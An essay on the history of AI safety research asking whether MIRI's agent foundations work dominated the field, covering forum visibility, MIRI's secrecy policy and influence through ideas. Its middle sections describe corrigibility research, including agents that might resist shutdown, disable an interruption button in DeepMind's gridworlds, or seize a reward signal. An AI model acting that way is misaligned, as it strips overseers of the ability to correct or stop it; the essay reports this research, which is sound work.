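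The way the Alignment Forum started still favoured MIRI's subject. Habryka (2018) explained in *Announcing the new AI Alignment Forum* that the developers worked with MIRI to import everything from the old forum and redirect its web addresses. Someone who browses the archive for 2015 to 2017 will therefore find the contents of a site that MIRI built for its own agenda. Most of what OpenAI and DeepMind did in those years is on their own websites and in papers. The imported posts are also a small case of survivorship bias, since a closed forum would normally have vanished.

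The launch gave MIRI a prominent place. Habryka planned three introductory series, including one on learning human values by Rohin Shah of the Center for Human-Compatible AI, but the site opened with Garrabrant and Demski's "Embedded Agency". MIRI's *October 2018 newsletter* (2018) said that the series was timed to coincide with the launch. Every post also appeared automatically on LessWrong, where anyone could comment. When LessWrong users later voted on the best posts of 2018, the opening post of "Embedded Agency" came first. "The Rocket Alignment Problem", Yudkowsky's dialogue explaining why MIRI did such abstract research, came second. Only 59 of 430 eligible people voted, but they were LessWrong's closest readers.

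Someone who read only the forum, and read it evenly, would still have seen more work on other subjects than on alignment foundations, which limits how much the forum could have misled anyone. If 90 per cent of the alignment foundations work in the collection by Kirchner and colleagues, which runs to March 2022, had been on the forum, it would have made up 37 per cent of the forum's posts. If all of it had been there, the figure would have been 41 per cent.

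Reading the forum is not enough by itself to explain a belief that most of the field was agent foundations. The reader may also have concentrated on the most celebrated posts, focused on the years before 2018, or counted theory about human values as agent foundations, which takes the share above half even without the forum. All three explanations are plausible.

The number of people involved was also small. *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large*, a 2020 essay, reports that 94 people had posted on the Alignment Forum since late 2018, and that 37 of them worked on AI safety full-time, as far as the essay's writer knew. A few prolific contributors could easily set the tone of a forum that small, and the most prolific writers on foundations did so.

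### Yudkowsky's essays and fiction

Many people came to the subject through Yudkowsky. When Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld started GiveWell in 2007, acquaintances introduced them to the risks of advanced AI through Yudkowsky's and MIRI's views. Others came through *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, Yudkowsky's very long fan fiction. In LessWrong's 2013 user survey, 400 people, or 24 per cent of those who answered, said that the story had led them to the site. More than half had read all of it.

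A later survey, run by Open Philanthropy in 2020, covered people closer to the field. It asked 217 people, most of them doing or considering work to improve the long-term future, what had most increased the good they expected to do. Rose's *Introduction & Takeaways* lists Yudkowsky's writings among the seven strongest influences by several measures, along with Bostrom's writings, the Future of Humanity Institute and the careers adviser 80,000 Hours. OpenAI and LessWrong were in a second tier. Rose does not name MIRI in either group, although Open Philanthropy published only part of the ranking. The survey is weak evidence of how people entered the field before 2015, because most of the influences dated from 2015 to 2018 and Open Philanthropy invited mainly people whom it or its advisers already knew.

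These figures show that Yudkowsky was unusually visible. They are little evidence about agent foundations, because a story about a wizard teaches little of it. They also can't be used to calculate *r*, because the formula uses the chance of noticing each item and the surveys measured how much readers felt they had gained.

Adam Shimi, an alignment researcher, complained in an exchange on the Alignment Forum in late 2021 that people there and on LessWrong still promoted Yudkowsky's opinions heavily. Yudkowsky had just dismissed most of the field's work as "mostly fake or pointless or predictable", and Shimi feared that newcomers who trusted the field's founder would conclude that nobody was doing anything valuable. Three people Shimi had mentored believed they had to learn a lot of advanced mathematics before they could contribute at all.

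Shimi later added a note that these were impressions and frustrations, not established facts. They are still useful testimony from a regular participant, and the three students fit the visibility argument because they took the most prominent work for the whole field. But the exchange took place after 2020, and Yudkowsky was not advertising agent foundations in it. Rob Bensinger, who worked at MIRI, explained that Yudkowsky thought nothing anyone had done, including at MIRI, had made much difference relative to the size of the problem. By 2021, a newcomer who read Yudkowsky would have found him despairing about every approach.

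### Press coverage

Nobody appears to have published a count of news stories about MIRI or any other safety group of the period, so claims about its media prominence rest on examples. The examples from before 2022 have little to do with agent foundations. Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* (2018) covered MIRI because the institute had decided to stop publishing most of its research. The story described OpenAI as another prominent nonprofit doing AI research and quoted its policy director, Jack Clark, who thought other groups could learn from the consequences of MIRI's decision.

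Yudkowsky became much better known to the general public after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. In March 2023 *Time* magazine published his essay calling for an indefinite worldwide halt to large training runs, and in 2025 he and Soares published a bestselling book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. This fame came too late to affect what anyone noticed between 2015 and 2020, but it may well affect what people notice when they look back. Someone who first heard of AI safety in 2023 and looked into its history would probably start with the most famous person in it and go on to LessWrong. The chance of noticing a paper can keep changing for years after it comes out, so *r* may be higher for today's readers than it was for anyone at the time.

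### MIRI's decision to stop publishing

From 2018, however, MIRI deliberately made its research less visible. Soares (2018), in *2018 update our new research directions*, announced that most of the institute's results would be "nondisclosed-by-default". Staff would keep a result internal unless they explicitly decided to release it, usually because they expected a specific safety benefit.

The main argument for secrecy was that a successful theory of alignment might also help people build more powerful AI. Soares compared MIRI's possible insights to interval arithmetic and probability theory. Interval arithmetic computes with upper and lower bounds to show how large the error could be. It makes calculations more reliable but doesn't speed anything up, so anyone who discovered it could safely publish it. Researchers needed probability theory to discover machine learning, even though one can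 program a network to recognise cats without thinking about it much. Soares could not tell in advance whether MIRI's insights would be more like interval arithmetic or probability theory. If they were like probability theory, publishing them might do harm, and it could take five or ten years to find out.

Other reasons for the policy concerned the researchers themselves. Some had noticed that they shied away from ideas that might turn out to be dangerous, and they reported thinking more freely at retreats where everyone agreed to keep the discussions private. Writing for outsiders also took time, and Soares doubted that outsiders gained much from half-finished ideas. MIRI expected the policy to make it harder to recruit, raise money and get comments from other scientists, and it said these drawbacks were why it had not adopted the policy years earlier.

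Secrecy lowers *r* directly. Suppose researchers would have been five times as likely to notice a result in agent foundations as any other, but half of the agent foundations results stay private. Then *r* falls from 5 to 2.5, and a true share of 20 per cent looks like 38 per cent instead of 56. At least one result on a core topic did stay private for a time. Soares mentioned having found a solution to the original version of the problem of agents that approve their own successors, and said a paper would be out "soon. Or, at least, eventually."

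The policy made MIRI a smaller part of the visible field, but it also made agent foundations a larger share of MIRI's visible work. The institute went on publishing some agent foundations, above all "Embedded Agency". It said much less about its newer research, which involved writing software in the programming language Haskell and looking for an alternative to the usual way of training neural networks. In the exchange with Shimi, another participant listed what an outsider could see of MIRI: a large public body of work on decision theory and logic, a machine-learning agenda that had ended, and a private programme about which the outsider knew only that it employed Haskell programmers. Bensinger agreed that people could reasonably have thought MIRI did little besides agent foundations, and said that this had once been true.

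### What machine-learning researchers saw

For most people working on AI, *r* was probably well below 1. *We Should Prepare for a Larger Representation of Academia in AI Safety* says that academics will mostly read work that is at least on arXiv as a paper. If 90 per cent of foundations work was on the forum, only 10 per cent was on arXiv, compared with about 31 per cent of everything else in Kirchner and colleagues' collection. For someone who read only the papers, *r* would then be about 0.3, and foundations would have seemed to be 12 per cent of the field. These figures are rough, but such a reader would almost certainly have underestimated foundations' share.

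The best-known AI safety papers came from outside MIRI. Thousands of later papers cite "Concrete Problems", and OpenAI's work on learning from human comparisons is about as famous. Soares acknowledged that machine-learning researchers "aren't running around using logical induction or functional decision theory", and said that such theories were never meant to help them in their work. Even within AI safety, most people looked at MIRI "kind of funny" when its staff got excited about logical induction. A machine-learning researcher who heard of AI safety between 2016 and 2020 could easily have concluded that it was a branch of reinforcement learning.

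Much relevant research was also invisible because nobody described it as AI safety. *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large* estimates its size by starting from between 84,000 and 103,000 academics working on AI, multiplying by rough guesses at how much of their work bears on the long-term problem, and counting each unit of that work as a fifth as useful as deliberate safety research. The resulting estimate is still about as large as the contribution of all the organisations that worked deliberately on safety.

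The essay acknowledges that that estimate is very uncertain, and several commenters thought the discount for academic work should be much larger. One guessed that the deliberate safety researchers had done about 70 per cent of the useful work, because people who are trying to do something else will rarely solve the hardest parts of alignment. Even if he was right, there were a great many papers on related problems that a LessWrong reader was unlikely to come across.

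But some of the overlooked academic work was theoretical. The essay's examples include AIXI, a mathematical model from 2000 of an ideal learning agent with unlimited computing power. They also include the Gödel machine, a 2003 design for a program that rewrites itself only after proving that the change is an improvement, which is very close to MIRI's problem of trusting a successor. Academics also studied how groups of idealised agents reach decisions. An observer who missed the universities would have missed some work on agent foundations, in the broad sense, and much more on machine learning.

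The visibility ratio therefore depends on the audience. It was above 1 for people who learned about AI safety from LessWrong, and may be even higher for people who read the old archives today. It was below 1 for machine-learning researchers, and may have been close to 1 for staff at the safety organisations, who heard about unpublished work from colleagues. So visibility bias can explain the dominance claim only when the person making it learned about the period mainly through the forums.

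### Other explanations for the claim

People could also come to believe the dominance claim without any visibility bias, perhaps by extending a true statement about the first half of the 2010s to later years. Agent foundations probably dominated technical work in 2013 and 2014, but the field changed quickly over the next two years, as Timelines records. Someone who formed a picture of the field in 2014 and never updated it would increasingly overestimate agent foundations' share of the work.

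Another possibility is that people use the term loosely. A speaker may use "agent foundations" for any theoretical work, anything by MIRI, or whatever people discussed on LessWrong. Someone who meant theory of any kind would be about right for the posts and papers that Kirchner and colleagues sorted, so visibility bias would not be needed to explain their view. The exchange between Shimi and Bensinger shows how two informed people could use the same words about MIRI and mean noticeably different bodies of research. Shimi had written that MIRI had contempt for experimental work and for anything other than decision theory and logic. When Bensinger objected, Shimi replied that this was roughly what he had believed, if "decision theory and logic" was expanded a bit to include other mathematical work. Bensinger did not consider this a slight difference.

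The claim is also useful in arguments. Critics of MIRI can use it to suggest that the field wasted its early years, and advocates of machine-learning approaches can use it to present their own work as a fresh start. People sympathetic to MIRI can use it to claim credit for having been there when nobody else was. None of them need to be dishonest to do this. Shimi explained that he had been frustrated and had stated impressions as if they were facts, and many sweeping statements about the period probably began the same way.

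These explanations make different predictions:

| Explanation | What one should find if it is right |
|---|---|
| Visibility bias | Estimates depend on what people read. Forum readers guess too high and machine-learning researchers too low. Both move towards the true share after seeing the counts. |
| Stretched dates | Estimates are accurate for 2013–14 and get worse for later years. The error is largest among people who knew the field early and then lost touch with it. |
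| Loose terms | People give high estimates for "agent foundations" but sort many papers from outside its core topics under that heading. Their estimates fall once they have a definition. |
| Convenience in argument | Estimates depend on what people are arguing for, whatever they have read, and change little after they see the counts. |

Visibility bias differs from the other explanations in predicting that some people should underestimate agent foundations because of what they read. Stretched dates and loose terms would not lead a machine-learning researcher to underestimate its share. Convenience might, if the researcher wanted to play down MIRI's part in the field's history, but then reading habits should make no difference.

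People's response to counts can help test whether visibility bias explains their belief, because people tend to revise beliefs of this kind when corrected. Han and colleagues cite a review by Leonardo Bursztyn and David Yang of 79 papers on people's misperceptions of others' opinions and behaviour. In field studies, telling people the truth generally corrected the mistake. Visibility bias would not easily explain why someone still insisted that agent foundations was most of the field in 2019 after seeing the figures and agreeing on what the term meant.

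Nobody seems to have run this test, or to have asked a sample of people what they think the shares were. Existing surveys asked what people wanted to read or what had influenced them. A few statements by insiders give some idea of what they believed, and these do not suggest that everyone overestimated agent foundations. In 2018 Soares, MIRI's director, thought that outreach and field-building made up a large majority of the world's research activity motivated by the risks of advanced AI, so he evidently did not believe that most of the field was doing MIRI's kind of research.

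*The academic contribution to AI safety seems large* errs in the opposite direction from the one the visibility argument predicts. It states that about half of MIRI's research since 2016 had been on its machine-learning agenda. That was the plan in 2016, but the work ended well before 2020. MIRI had announced the plan prominently, and the end of the work attracted much less notice. A well-informed observer therefore relied on the most visible evidence about MIRI and underestimated how much of its work was on agent foundations.

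## Whether influence justifies the claim

Agent foundations could have shaped AI safety without accounting for most of its papers. The best argument for this rests on timing. In the early 2010s, people who worried about catastrophic risk from AI mostly learned about it from MIRI, Yudkowsky or Bostrom. When OpenAI, DeepMind and Berkeley built safety teams a few years later, their researchers needed problems to study, and MIRI had already written some down. The new teams ran experiments, but often on dangers first identified by reasoning about an ideal agent. On this account, theory still influenced which problems the field studied after theorists had become a minority.

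Readers can use papers, interviews and grant reports from the period to check how much the new teams drew on ideas, people and arguments from MIRI, and what they got from elsewhere.

### Corrigibility at DeepMind and Berkeley

Corrigibility is the clearest case of a concept spreading. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) defined a corrigible system as one that "cooperates with what its creators regard as a corrective intervention", although a rational agent would by default have reason to resist. Three of the four researchers worked at MIRI, and the fourth, Stuart Armstrong, was at Oxford. In their version of the shutdown-button problem, the agent must also build only sub-agents that obey the button.

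"Corrigibility" examined approaches including utility indifference, which Armstrong had proposed in 2010. If the agent expects 50 points from carrying on, its designers arrange for it to receive 50 points when it shuts down. It then gains nothing by resisting shutdown, but it also has no reason to keep the shutdown button working. When MIRI announced the paper in October 2014, it said that no proposal yet met all the requirements and that the problem remained "wide-open".

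Armstrong then took a version of the problem to DeepMind. In 2016 he and Laurent Orseau, a researcher there, introduced "safe interruptibility", which an agent has if it doesn't learn to seek or avoid interruptions. Newspapers called it "Google's big red button". *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017), which extended the idea to groups of agents, objected that installing a kill switch is easy and the hard part is training an agent not to avoid it. Orseau and Armstrong found that some standard learning methods already have the property. Q-learning, for example, estimates the value of the best available action whatever the agent did, so an interruption doesn't distort what it learns. Methods that learn from the agent's actual behaviour may need modification.

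The next year DeepMind turned the problem into a test. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) describes small worlds of at most ten by ten cells. In one, a robot earns 50 points for reaching a goal and loses a point for every step. The short route passes through a cell that has a 50 per cent chance of stopping the robot, which then keeps losing points until the episode ends, after at most 100 steps. A button a few steps out of the way disables the interruption, so pressing it raises the robot's expected reward. Leike and colleagues wanted a robot that would ignore the button, and scored it with a second function, hidden from the robot, that did not count interrupted episodes. They tried two recent learning algorithms on all their environments. Both became good at earning the visible reward but did badly by the hidden score on problems of this kind, as Leike and colleagues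 had expected, since neither had a mechanism for handling them.

At Berkeley, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, called their model "similar in spirit" to MIRI's shutdown problem and then solved it differently. As in Berkeley's earlier game, the robot serves a human without being sure what the human wants. Suppose it is considering an action worth *U* to the human. It can act at once, switch itself off for a value of zero, or propose the action and let the human decide. A rational human will allow the action only if *U* is positive. Compared with the better of the other two options, the robot gains

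$$\Delta = E[\max(U,0)] - \max(E[U],0) \geq 0$$

by waiting. If there is a 70 per cent chance that the action is worth 10 and a 30 per cent chance that it is worth −20, acting at once is worth 1 on average. Waiting is worth 7, because the human will block the bad case, so Δ is 6. The robot has a positive reason to leave its switch alone, whereas the MIRI paper had at best made it indifferent. The reason disappears if the robot is already certain of *U*, and a human who makes mistakes can turn it into a reason to disable the switch.

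Ryan Carey tested this Berkeley solution against MIRI's requirements in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017). He showed that the robot can violate all of them if its designers give it a faulty model of what the human might want. So within three years, researchers at DeepMind and Berkeley had taken up a problem from MIRI's agenda.

The term "corrigibility" stayed in use. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) has a section on it, and *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) repeats the MIRI definition word for word, though its co-author Critch had worked at MIRI. According to *Human Control* (2023), no algorithm developed by then satisfied all of the original criteria. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) still starts from the 2015 formulation, then changes it, for example by replacing the button with any request to shut down.

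However, corrigibility was outside the four core topics of MIRI's agenda. The off-switch model and the gridworlds do not use Löb's theorem or logical uncertainty. They are good evidence that MIRI influenced other researchers, but much weaker evidence that agent foundations in the narrow sense did.

### Inner alignment

A second concept spread even faster. In June 2019 Hubinger and colleagues published *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, about trained networks that themselves search for ways to meet an objective. They called such a network a "mesa-optimizer" and the task of matching its objective to the one used in training "inner alignment". They described their work as "still only speculative".

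By August, researchers at Berkeley and OpenAI were using this vocabulary in interviews. Rohin Shah, then a doctoral student at CHAI in Berkeley, said in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Rohin Shah* that if general AI arrived soon through roughly current techniques, it would probably be a mesa-optimizer. He had adopted the word within two months, but he used it differently from the original definition, which requires an explicit objective. Shah expected a jumble of heuristics that nobody could separate into "the objectives" and "the intelligence".

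Later surveys treat the concept as standard. *Large Language Model Alignment* (2023) credits Hubinger and colleagues with the first definition of inner alignment. In *AI Alignment*, Ji, Qiu and colleagues (2023) include mesa-optimization among the factors that could worsen misalignment, and they cite MIRI's 2014 agenda when they introduce the term "AI alignment". Most of their survey covers other topics, including human feedback, robustness, interpretability and governance.

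Ngo makes a stronger claim for this vocabulary in *The ML ontology and the alignment ontology*, arguing that it prevailed because it described language models better. Machine-learning researchers used to assume that people give an AI goals by setting its reward function, so even an instruction in plain English did not fit their framework. Alignment researchers already had concepts for instructions, corrigibility and "situational awareness", a system's knowledge of what it is and where it is running. The argument is plausible for instructions and situational awareness, but neither concept came from agent foundations. To show how the concept of situational awareness spread, Ngo cites a talk that Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy gave at OpenAI.

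### Paul Christiano and the movement of people

Christiano is the best example of someone who went from MIRI's subject to machine learning. In November 2012 he took part in MIRI's first research workshop with Yudkowsky, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász. MIRI (2013) reported that the result on how a probabilistic logic can refer to its own truth came out of that week. Less than five years later, Christiano was at OpenAI, where he asked contractors to compare pairs of clips of a simulated robot and choose the one that looked better.

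Christiano, then a student of theoretical computer science, brought ideas to MIRI as well as taking some away. MIRI's *Probabilistic Metamathematics and the Definability of Truth* (2013) states that he came up with the approach and that the workshops developed it. In 2018 he told 80,000 Hours that his overall picture of alignment had "changed a ton since six years ago", which was about the time of the workshop.

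Christiano later described two threads behind the work on human feedback. He told TIME in 2023 that he had been thinking about alignment for a long time and that learning from feedback was "a very early and natural step" towards a solution. The second thread was a community of researchers, especially in robotics, who were already studying how to learn a reward function for tasks that are hard to specify. MIRI and LessWrong can claim some credit for the first thread, because in 2012 there were few other places to discuss alignment, but not much for the second.

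Christiano said that he had worked on experiments for four years largely because experimental alignment research was undeveloped and he could help to start it. In 2021 he left OpenAI, mainly to return to theory, and founded the Alignment Research Center. A researcher could therefore keep a leaning toward theory while publishing experiments, though in Christiano's case a doctorate in learning theory explains that leaning at least as well as a week with MIRI does.

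The evidence is thinner for researchers other than Christiano. Open Philanthropy wrote in 2016 that MIRI had inspired, assisted or incubated a number of researchers who seemed to be doing useful work, but did not list them. According to MIRI's newsletter, Jan Leike became a research adviser to MIRI in early 2017, while he was at DeepMind and shortly before the gridworlds paper. His advisory role shows that the two groups were in contact, but not who influenced whom.

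### The arguments for taking the risk seriously

MIRI probably had the most influence on the reasons people gave for doing safety research at all. Open Philanthropy knew of detailed public writing by MIRI on aligning an AI's values that dated back to 2001, when very few others were paying attention to the problem. The foundation credited MIRI with making the problem clearer and better known, though it did not think MIRI was the first to discuss the danger. Its technical advisers broadly agreed that this early work deserved support, but they had a low opinion of MIRI's recent mathematics.

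Empirical teams also gave long-term reasons for their experiments. Leike and colleagues cited Bostrom's *Superintelligence* in their opening sentence, along with Russell and Stephen Hawking, and said they had chosen their problems with very powerful AI in mind. A robot in a ten-by-ten grid poses no danger, so the off-switch test mainly interests people who already accept an argument about what capable agents will do. The test's reliance on that argument is the best evidence that experimental work could lean towards theory.

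The argument also had sources outside MIRI. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues began with Alan Turing, who suggested in a 1951 radio talk that people might keep control of intelligent machines by "turning off the power at strategic moments". They cited Omohundro for the claim that an agent will protect itself in order to reach its goal, and Russell for a short version of it, that you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead. They also presented their model as a generalisation of the textbook picture of AI, in which a rational agent maximises expected utility. A researcher who had never heard of LessWrong could have learned to reason about idealised agents from the textbook Russell co-wrote.

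By the end of the period, some of the original arguments were losing support. In 2020, Ben Garfinkel, a researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute, wrote in *AMA or discuss my 80K podcast episode* that over about three years people in effective altruism had come to think sudden leaps in AI were less likely and to worry about a wider range of dangers. Garfinkel warned that this recollection might be exaggerated and might reflect only his own surroundings.

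Open Philanthropy believed that MIRI's undiplomatic writing about alignment had often made mainstream AI researchers more dismissive of the problem, or reluctant to work on it for fear of being associated with MIRI. That kind of influence would have made the field smaller, which hardly counts as dominating it.

### Roots in academic machine learning

Much of the new teams' work had a separate history. Russell worked on inverse reinforcement learning, which infers what someone wants from how they behave, long before CHAI existed. He and Andrew Ng published algorithms for it in 2000, the year Yudkowsky founded MIRI. The Berkeley game between a human and a robot grew out of it. *The Oversight Game* (2025) notes that two groups introduced such games independently, Alan Fern and colleagues in 2014 and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues in 2016. Fern's group described an assistant helping someone whose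 goal it cannot see, and proved that finding the assistant's best action is extremely hard computationally, even in a world without randomness.

In the gridworlds paper, Leike and colleagues name a source for seven of their eight problems, so readers can check a whole list at once.

| Problem | Source that Leike and colleagues give |
|---|---|
| Safe interruptibility | Orseau and Armstrong, 2016 |
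| Avoiding side effects | Amodei and colleagues, 2016 |
| Behaving the same without a supervisor | Armstrong, 2017 |
| Reward gaming | Clark and Amodei, 2016 |
| Self-modification | None |
| Distributional shift | Quiñonero Candela and colleagues, 2009 |
| Robustness to adversaries | Auer and colleagues, 2002; Szegedy and colleagues, 2013 |
| Safe exploration | Pecka and Svoboda, 2014 |

Three problems come from ordinary machine learning, two from researchers at OpenAI and Google, and two involve Armstrong. None is credited to a MIRI paper, although the discussion of interruptibility cites the corrigibility paper. Self-modification, the only problem with no named source, is the closest to MIRI's work on trusting a successor. Even for avoiding side effects, the paper cites an academic precursor, a 1994 article by Daniel Weld and Oren Etzioni on writing explicit safety constraints.

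The DeepMind paper's introduction lists four efforts to turn worries about AI into technical problems, and two of them are MIRI's agendas of 2014 and 2016. The paper therefore gives MIRI half the credit for defining the field's problems in general, but almost none for the particular problems that DeepMind chose.

### Disagreement with MIRI before 2020

Researchers who knew MIRI's approach well often rejected it openly. *Daniel Dewey on MIRI's Highly Reliable Agent Design Work* quotes Victoria Krakovna of DeepMind, who defended the institute's work in August 2017. She called it "somewhat controversial" but valued it for resting on assumptions "that other groups are not exploring". Open Philanthropy had also valued MIRI's work for adding variety a year earlier.

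Two years later AI Impacts interviewed several researchers about the case for worrying. Christiano made up a figure, as he cheerfully admitted, of 10 per cent for how much worse the future would be on average because people failed to align AI. He thought this lower than the estimate of anyone at MIRI and higher than that of almost everyone else. AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano* records where he thought the disagreement lay:

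- **The small target.** A common argument is that good goals are a tiny part of all possible goals, so designers will probably miss them. Christiano replied that programs that do your taxes are also a tiny part of all possible programs, and people manage to write those.
- **How hard such problems are.** He thought that a cleanly stated problem about algorithms usually turns out either to be impossible or to yield within a century of work, often much sooner. If alignment is soluble, it may therefore be fairly easy.
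- **Prosaic AI.** The dispute behind his 2016 blog post had not gone away. Christiano thought that part of MIRI's reason for pessimism was that doing things right is much harder than just doing them.
- **Inner alignment.** He was hopeful about inspecting networks, verifying them and training them on deliberately difficult cases. MIRI was pessimistic about all of these.

Christiano added that he and MIRI had debated prosaic AI without making much progress. Their disagreement was already public by early 2017, when MIRI's newsletter mentioned a post on why its researchers and Christiano were pursuing different directions.

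Adam Gleave, another doctoral student at CHAI, put about a 10 per cent chance on what he called the "hard-mode MIRI version of the world", in which anything not designed from mathematical principles fails dangerously and without warning. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Adam Gleave*, he put another 20 to 30 per cent on people solving the problem in the normal course of research, and the rest on worlds where safety work makes a difference. He called MIRI's view productive for finding problems but added, "I think it's probably not the world we actually live in". Shah had less faith than MIRI in neat formal theories of intelligence and proofs of safety, and more faith in researchers' ability to fix problems as they appeared.

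These three are not a fair sample. According to *Takeaways from safety by default interviews*, AI Impacts chose relatively optimistic people, which almost guaranteed disagreement with MIRI. But the interviews do show that researchers at OpenAI and CHAI, two of the main centres, could reject MIRI's approach while working full-time on alignment.

The interviews also show how far MIRI remained a point of reference. The interviewers sometimes raised it, as might be expected since MIRI had once funded AI Impacts, but Gleave brought up MIRI's viewpoint himself. Shah disputed MIRI's conclusion using an idea he had learned from Yudkowsky. To explain why trained networks do not behave like the utility maximisers in MIRI's arguments, he cited Yudkowsky's essay on how evolution gave humans a set of useful habits instead of a single drive to reproduce.

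### Citations to MIRI's papers

Citations ought to help measure this influence, but no published count seems to cover MIRI's papers for 2015 to 2020. The closest available evidence suggests that other work had more influence. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) picks four "seed papers" that shaped technical alignment, each with more than 1,000 citations on Google Scholar. All four are about learning from human feedback or building helpful assistants, and none is from MIRI. But the choice rested partly on expert judgement, and only one of the four, Christiano and colleagues' paper on human preferences, appeared before 2021.

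*AI safety* (Juric, Sandic and Brcic, 2020) analysed the field's literature, found a significant increase in research from 2015, and named value alignment as the most important long-term topic. MIRI had been promoting that topic for nearly twenty years, but so had people working on inverse reinforcement learning, though in different words. A count of papers on value alignment therefore can't show how much credit each group deserves.

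Even a full citation count would miss some influence, such as Shah's debt to Yudkowsky's essay, which would appear in no bibliography. It would also count a critic's citation the same as a follower's, and researchers may keep citing a definition for years after losing interest in the theory around it. Christiano said in *AMA* in 2021 that people at MIRI had many ideas they had not really written up, but he doubted that those ideas circulated much outside the institute. If he was right, a citation count misses little outside influence by leaving them out.

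### How researchers later judged MIRI

*Big Picture AI Safety*, which the research nonprofit FAR AI published in 2024, draws on interviews with 17 people in AI safety between March 2023 and February 2024, after ChatGPT's release. The interviewer asked, among other things, what mistakes the field had made.

Nine people complained of too much reliance on abstract arguments for AI risk, above all Yudkowsky's essays and Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. Alex Turner cited Bostrom's warning that reinforcement learning would teach an AI to care about reward itself and so to seize control of the reward signal. Turner thought this might happen in some systems but was not inherent to the method. Jamie Bernardi said that modern systems got their power from huge quantities of data, whereas people had expected an agent that would reason its way to general intelligence from first principles.

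Fewer people criticised the research. Four thought that past work had been too theoretical, and two of the 17 faulted MIRI for relying on idealised models of agents such as AIXI. Cotra thought that researchers like those at MIRI had been too secretive. The gap between nine and two fits the documents from before 2020, in which the arguments spread much more widely than the mathematics.

Hubinger defended MIRI by saying that when it did most of its theoretical work, there were no capable general-purpose models to experiment on, so theory was the best anyone could do. Experiments, he said, had looked "way less good three, four years ago". This is a reasonable defence of studying deception or inner alignment on paper in 2019, but it is less convincing for the whole period, since Christiano, Leike and others had been running useful experiments on games and simulated robots since 2017.

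The interviewer warned that the 17 respondents were not necessarily representative. Some MIRI staff were invited, but none was available to take part. The interviewer considered this "especially problematic" because so many respondents criticised the institute. The numbers are also minimums, because respondents did not all discuss the same subjects. The other 15 did not necessarily approve of MIRI's models.

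### From influence to dominance

A school dominates by influence only if it determines which problems other researchers work on, or what they accept as an answer, so that they would have done substantially different work without it. Shared vocabulary isn't enough, because researchers can borrow a school's terms and use them to do different research. Economists still talk about utility, as Jeremy Bentham did, but that doesn't mean Bentham's followers dominate economics.

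Corrigibility comes closest to meeting this standard. DeepMind and Berkeley studied a problem that MIRI had formulated, and Carey judged Berkeley's solution by MIRI's requirements. But the Berkeley researchers had their own model and an older source for the worry, and might well have arrived at the off-switch problem anyway. The term "inner alignment" gave researchers a name for a danger they had discussed only loosely before, and some of them soon changed its meaning. Learning from human feedback does not meet the standard, because roboticists and reinforcement-learning researchers were already doing it. Most work on robustness doesn't meet it either. The core of agent foundations is furthest from meeting it, because hardly anyone outside MIRI and a few academic groups adopted its problems. The researchers best placed to do so explained publicly why they had not.

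Early AI safety researchers commonly pictured AI as an agent with a goal and asked what such an agent would do. This habit gave the field a theoretical tilt, visible even in DeepMind's experiments, and may have been a deeper influence than any particular problem. But it appears equally in the work of Omohundro and Bostrom and in Russell's textbook. Someone who means this habit by "dominated" is making a claim about rational-agent models, which MIRI shared with much of academic AI, rather than about agent foundations.

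## How researchers have retold the period since 2022

Many of the researchers whom FAR AI interviewed in 2023 and 2024 thought the field had relied too much on abstract arguments. Richard Ngo's 2026 series *What just happened?* gives almost the opposite account. In it, the field began by treating alignment as a hard scientific problem but gave up that approach over the next ten years, until most of its members were improving whatever systems the AI companies were building.

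Ngo saw part of this firsthand. He joined DeepMind in 2018, worked on its safety team, left in 2020 to do research at Cambridge, and went to OpenAI in 2021. For MIRI's early years, and for OpenAI before he arrived, he relies on published writing, two recent books and what colleagues have told him, and he often introduces these passages with "my understanding is". He also has a stake in the outcome, because he took up agent foundations himself two years before writing the series, after about five years of being fairly dismissive of it. He admits that readers could suspect him of "talking my book".

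### Ngo's list of early achievements

Ngo calls the early rationalist community "a beacon of intellectual clarity". He supports this with about fifteen examples, which sort roughly as follows.

| Subject | Ngo's examples |
|---|---|
| Agent foundations | Christiano and others on how a probabilistic logic can refer to its own truth; programs that cooperate by proof; decision theory by Yudkowsky and Wei Dai |
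| Arguments about advanced AI | Omohundro on the resources and self-protection that most goals call for; Yudkowsky on how fast an AI could improve itself; Yudkowsky's debates with Hanson; the idea that a trained system may have goals of its own |
| Bostrom's philosophy | Reasoning from the fact of one's own existence; "Astronomical Waste"; "The Fable of the Dragon-Tyrant" |
| Other subjects | Early cryptocurrency; prediction markets; signalling; game theory applied to politics; a theory of psychology from the group Leverage |

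Only three of the fifteen are on the core topics of MIRI's agenda. Ngo values them highly, and reports that a logic professor told him the result on truth belongs in every logic textbook. But the golden age he describes is one in which a small circle had good ideas about many things. He does not present it as a history of agent foundations or say how the circle's members divided their working time.

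For Ngo, the examples all reflect one view of how science advances, in which people develop new concepts, the concepts link up, and together they replace the old way of describing a subject. He thinks agent foundations is now the only part of alignment research that consistently aims at this, and so the only part he would promote without reservation. As a contrast, he cites a senior alignment researcher at Anthropic who told him that the best way to follow the company's progress was to use its model Claude and see how aligned it was.

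Like the FAR AI interviewees, Ngo does fault the early community for often treating informal, abstract arguments about AI risk as far more decisive than they were. He thinks its members should have kept clarifying those arguments instead of putting their effort into winning over sceptics.

### A small part of the field it founded

Ngo writes that MIRI became "a small, niche part of the field that it had founded", and he holds Open Philanthropy largely responsible. By his figures, MIRI received less than 10 per cent of Open Philanthropy's AI safety grants in 2017, while university groups received almost $10 million and OpenAI received most of the rest.

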